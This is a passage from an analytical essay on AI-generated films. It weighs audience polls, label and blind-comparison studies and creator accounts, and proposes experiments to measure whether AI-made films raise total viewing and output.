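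All of these experiments used text or chess, and most of the writers were ordinary people doing a short task for researchers. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also criticises the earlier studies for testing only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and users. Film students and professionals would be a much better test. They spend months on a project and throw out most of what a model gives them, so their work might well lose less variety than the story-writers' did.

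### What viewers tell pollsters

In surveys, most people say they would rather watch films made by people. In a July 2025 Ipsos poll of 1,085 American adults, 73% said so. Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* noted that opinions on AI-created content had hardly changed since the firm began asking a couple of years earlier. The Rundown AI's *‘Gods Don’t Give Gifts’ tests whether audiences want AI films* (2026) reports a September 2026 British Council survey of 2,001 British viewers aged 16 to 24. In that survey, 71% preferred productions made mainly by people, and 46% said extensive AI use made them less likely to watch. The same share thought AI could improve quality.

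Opinions depend a great deal on what the AI does. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 American adults about 15 uses, including these:

| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% |
| All images and sound, from a human-written script | 33% | 42% |
| The whole film, with no human actors or writers | 18% | 63% |
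| Replacing all the actors | 11% | 75% |

AI-assisted films therefore face little resistance if the tools are mostly doing effects. An AI-made film with a human writer is more divisive, but a third of Americans accept it. Objections are strongest when AI replaces actors, which is where a drama would save most on its cast. (Under-30s were more hostile than older people to several of these uses, including effects.)

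Few surveys ask directly about watching AI-made content. In YouGov's survey of 2,035 people in Britain in October 2025, 26% said they would engage with content they knew AI had created or helped create, and 53% said they would not. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal found that 23% of consumers accept a full-length film made by AI and 25% accept a half-hour show, according to TheWrap's *Consumers’ Time Spent With AI Platforms, Content to Increase 29% by 2029*. AI-made ads get a similar reception. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) found that 49% of Americans view them negatively and 19% positively.

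Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) measures net interest in AI-assisted content, which is the share of people who are more interested minus the share who are less interested. Net interest is positive among 13- to 17-year-olds in every medium and sharply negative among 18- to 24-year-olds. For films and shows with AI-written scripts, the gap between the two groups is 58 points. The younger group may grow more critical with age, or they may be the first audience that doesn't care whether AI was used.

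### Why stated dislike is a poor forecast

What people say about AI content in polls may not predict what they watch. Ipsos asked people how much they would prefer "human-driven content or AI-driven content", according to EMARKETER's *Humans still win the content race*. Viewers rarely face that choice. They choose between a particular thriller and a particular comedy, and may not know that a model made half the shots. Between 41% and 58% of the AI content that *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found on TikTok carried no label. Disliking AI also doesn't always stop people from using it; Gallup notes that young adults have become more negative about AI even as they adopt it.

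Some viewers do act on their dislike. For *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, Cheng (2026) spoke to a 22-year-old who noticed that an animated scene in Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* looked wrong and found it "really off-putting". He had already bought his ticket, but Roth was heavily criticized online after admitting that he had used generative AI. In a YouGov survey, 41% of respondents (and 61% of those under 30) said they could tell if a live-action film had an AI-generated character, but there is no record of the scenes they failed to notice.

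Even an accurate poll wouldn't settle whether a cheap film can cover its production cost, because it needs so few viewers. In YouGov's American survey, 53% said an AI-generated character would make them less interested in a live-action film, while 6% said it would make them more interested. Six percent of roughly 260 million American adults is about 16 million people, which is 40 times the audience that the $2 million film in the first section needed to cover its production cost, but too few for the $100 million film. The people who would be less interested are therefore a much bigger problem for the expensive film.

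Refusal to see AI-made films is a bigger problem in cinemas, where people go together, than on phones. If 53% of people refuse to see an AI-made film and couples go only when both partners are willing, about 22% of couples would be willing to go, assuming that the partners' opinions are independent. For a family of four, the figure is 5%. The real figures would be higher, because couples and families tend to agree more than strangers do.

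Polls can also understate how much visuals matter, because people probably take competent images for granted. YouGov's *Race and Film/TV Casting* (2026) asked 1,114 Americans what matters most to how much they like a film, and 67% chose the story, 16% the acting and 3% the visuals. If those answers reflect what viewers value, generative video mostly improves something few of them put first, and a film that meets every objection to AI may still bore them. But they might rank visuals higher after watching a film that looked like *Niu Lai*.

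### Films that the tools made possible

Creators and investors are more enthusiastic. In *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible*, Thorbecke (2026) expected slop at an AI film festival and was surprised by how human the films were. DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg, who is starting an AI studio, says that AI output was slop until the last couple of months and that lower costs will now lead to more films, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*. The same article reports that an AI-generated trailer, *The Gifted*, won a science fiction competition that puts $2.5 million towards turning it into a feature.

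*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, suggests how much work AI film production still takes. Its images are AI-generated, but its voices and music are human. Its maker, Zack London, says that about 31 people worked 60 hours a week on it for a year. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, those hours (up to 97,000) would cost $2.4 million, which a film-maker without backers can't afford. London's following from his short films should lower his marketing costs, but the Academy ruled the film ineligible for its animated feature award.

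These accounts are believable, but they come from people whose projects worked out. Festivals don't screen films abandoned after six months of bad renders, and audiences can't tell which of the films they see would have found money without AI. A better survey would ask film-makers now which projects they have shelved and why, then check in three years which ones exist. If AI has removed the main obstacle, projects shelved for lack of money should be finished far more often than those shelved for script trouble.

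### Testing total viewing and total output

In label experiments, people see one work at a time, so the results can't show whether someone put off by the label would watch another film or nothing. Blind comparisons have the same limit, and polls count people who object without measuring how many hours they watch. Doshi and Hauser assigned writers a task, so their results can't show whether AI would have led anyone to write more stories.

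YouTube may already have created a useful field test of AI labels. In May 2026 it announced that it would make them much more prominent, placing them directly below the player or, for short videos, on top of the video. Researchers could compare the change in views of AI videos with the change in views of other videos over the same weeks. A streaming service could test labels by varying where they appear, but it couldn't simply hide them from half its European members, because EU transparency rules for some AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026.

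To test whether AI-made films increase total viewing, a service could add a few hundred of them to the catalogue for one randomly chosen group of members but not for another. If both groups watched the same number of hours, every hour spent on the new films would have come from other titles. If the standard deviation of members' viewing hours is about equal to the average, the test would need about 630,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 0.5% change. Netflix could run a test this large, since its recommendation experiment followed more than eight million subscribers. The service could also compare cancellations between the groups to see whether members valued having the new films.

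Measuring output requires an experiment on film-makers. A film fund with 2,000 applicants could give half of them free computing by lottery, then count after two years how many in each group had finished a film and how many of those films had passed 100,000 viewers. The winners would probably finish more films. But their extra viewers would come mostly from films outside the study, so the fund could learn how many more films had found an audience, but not how many viewers other film-makers had lost.
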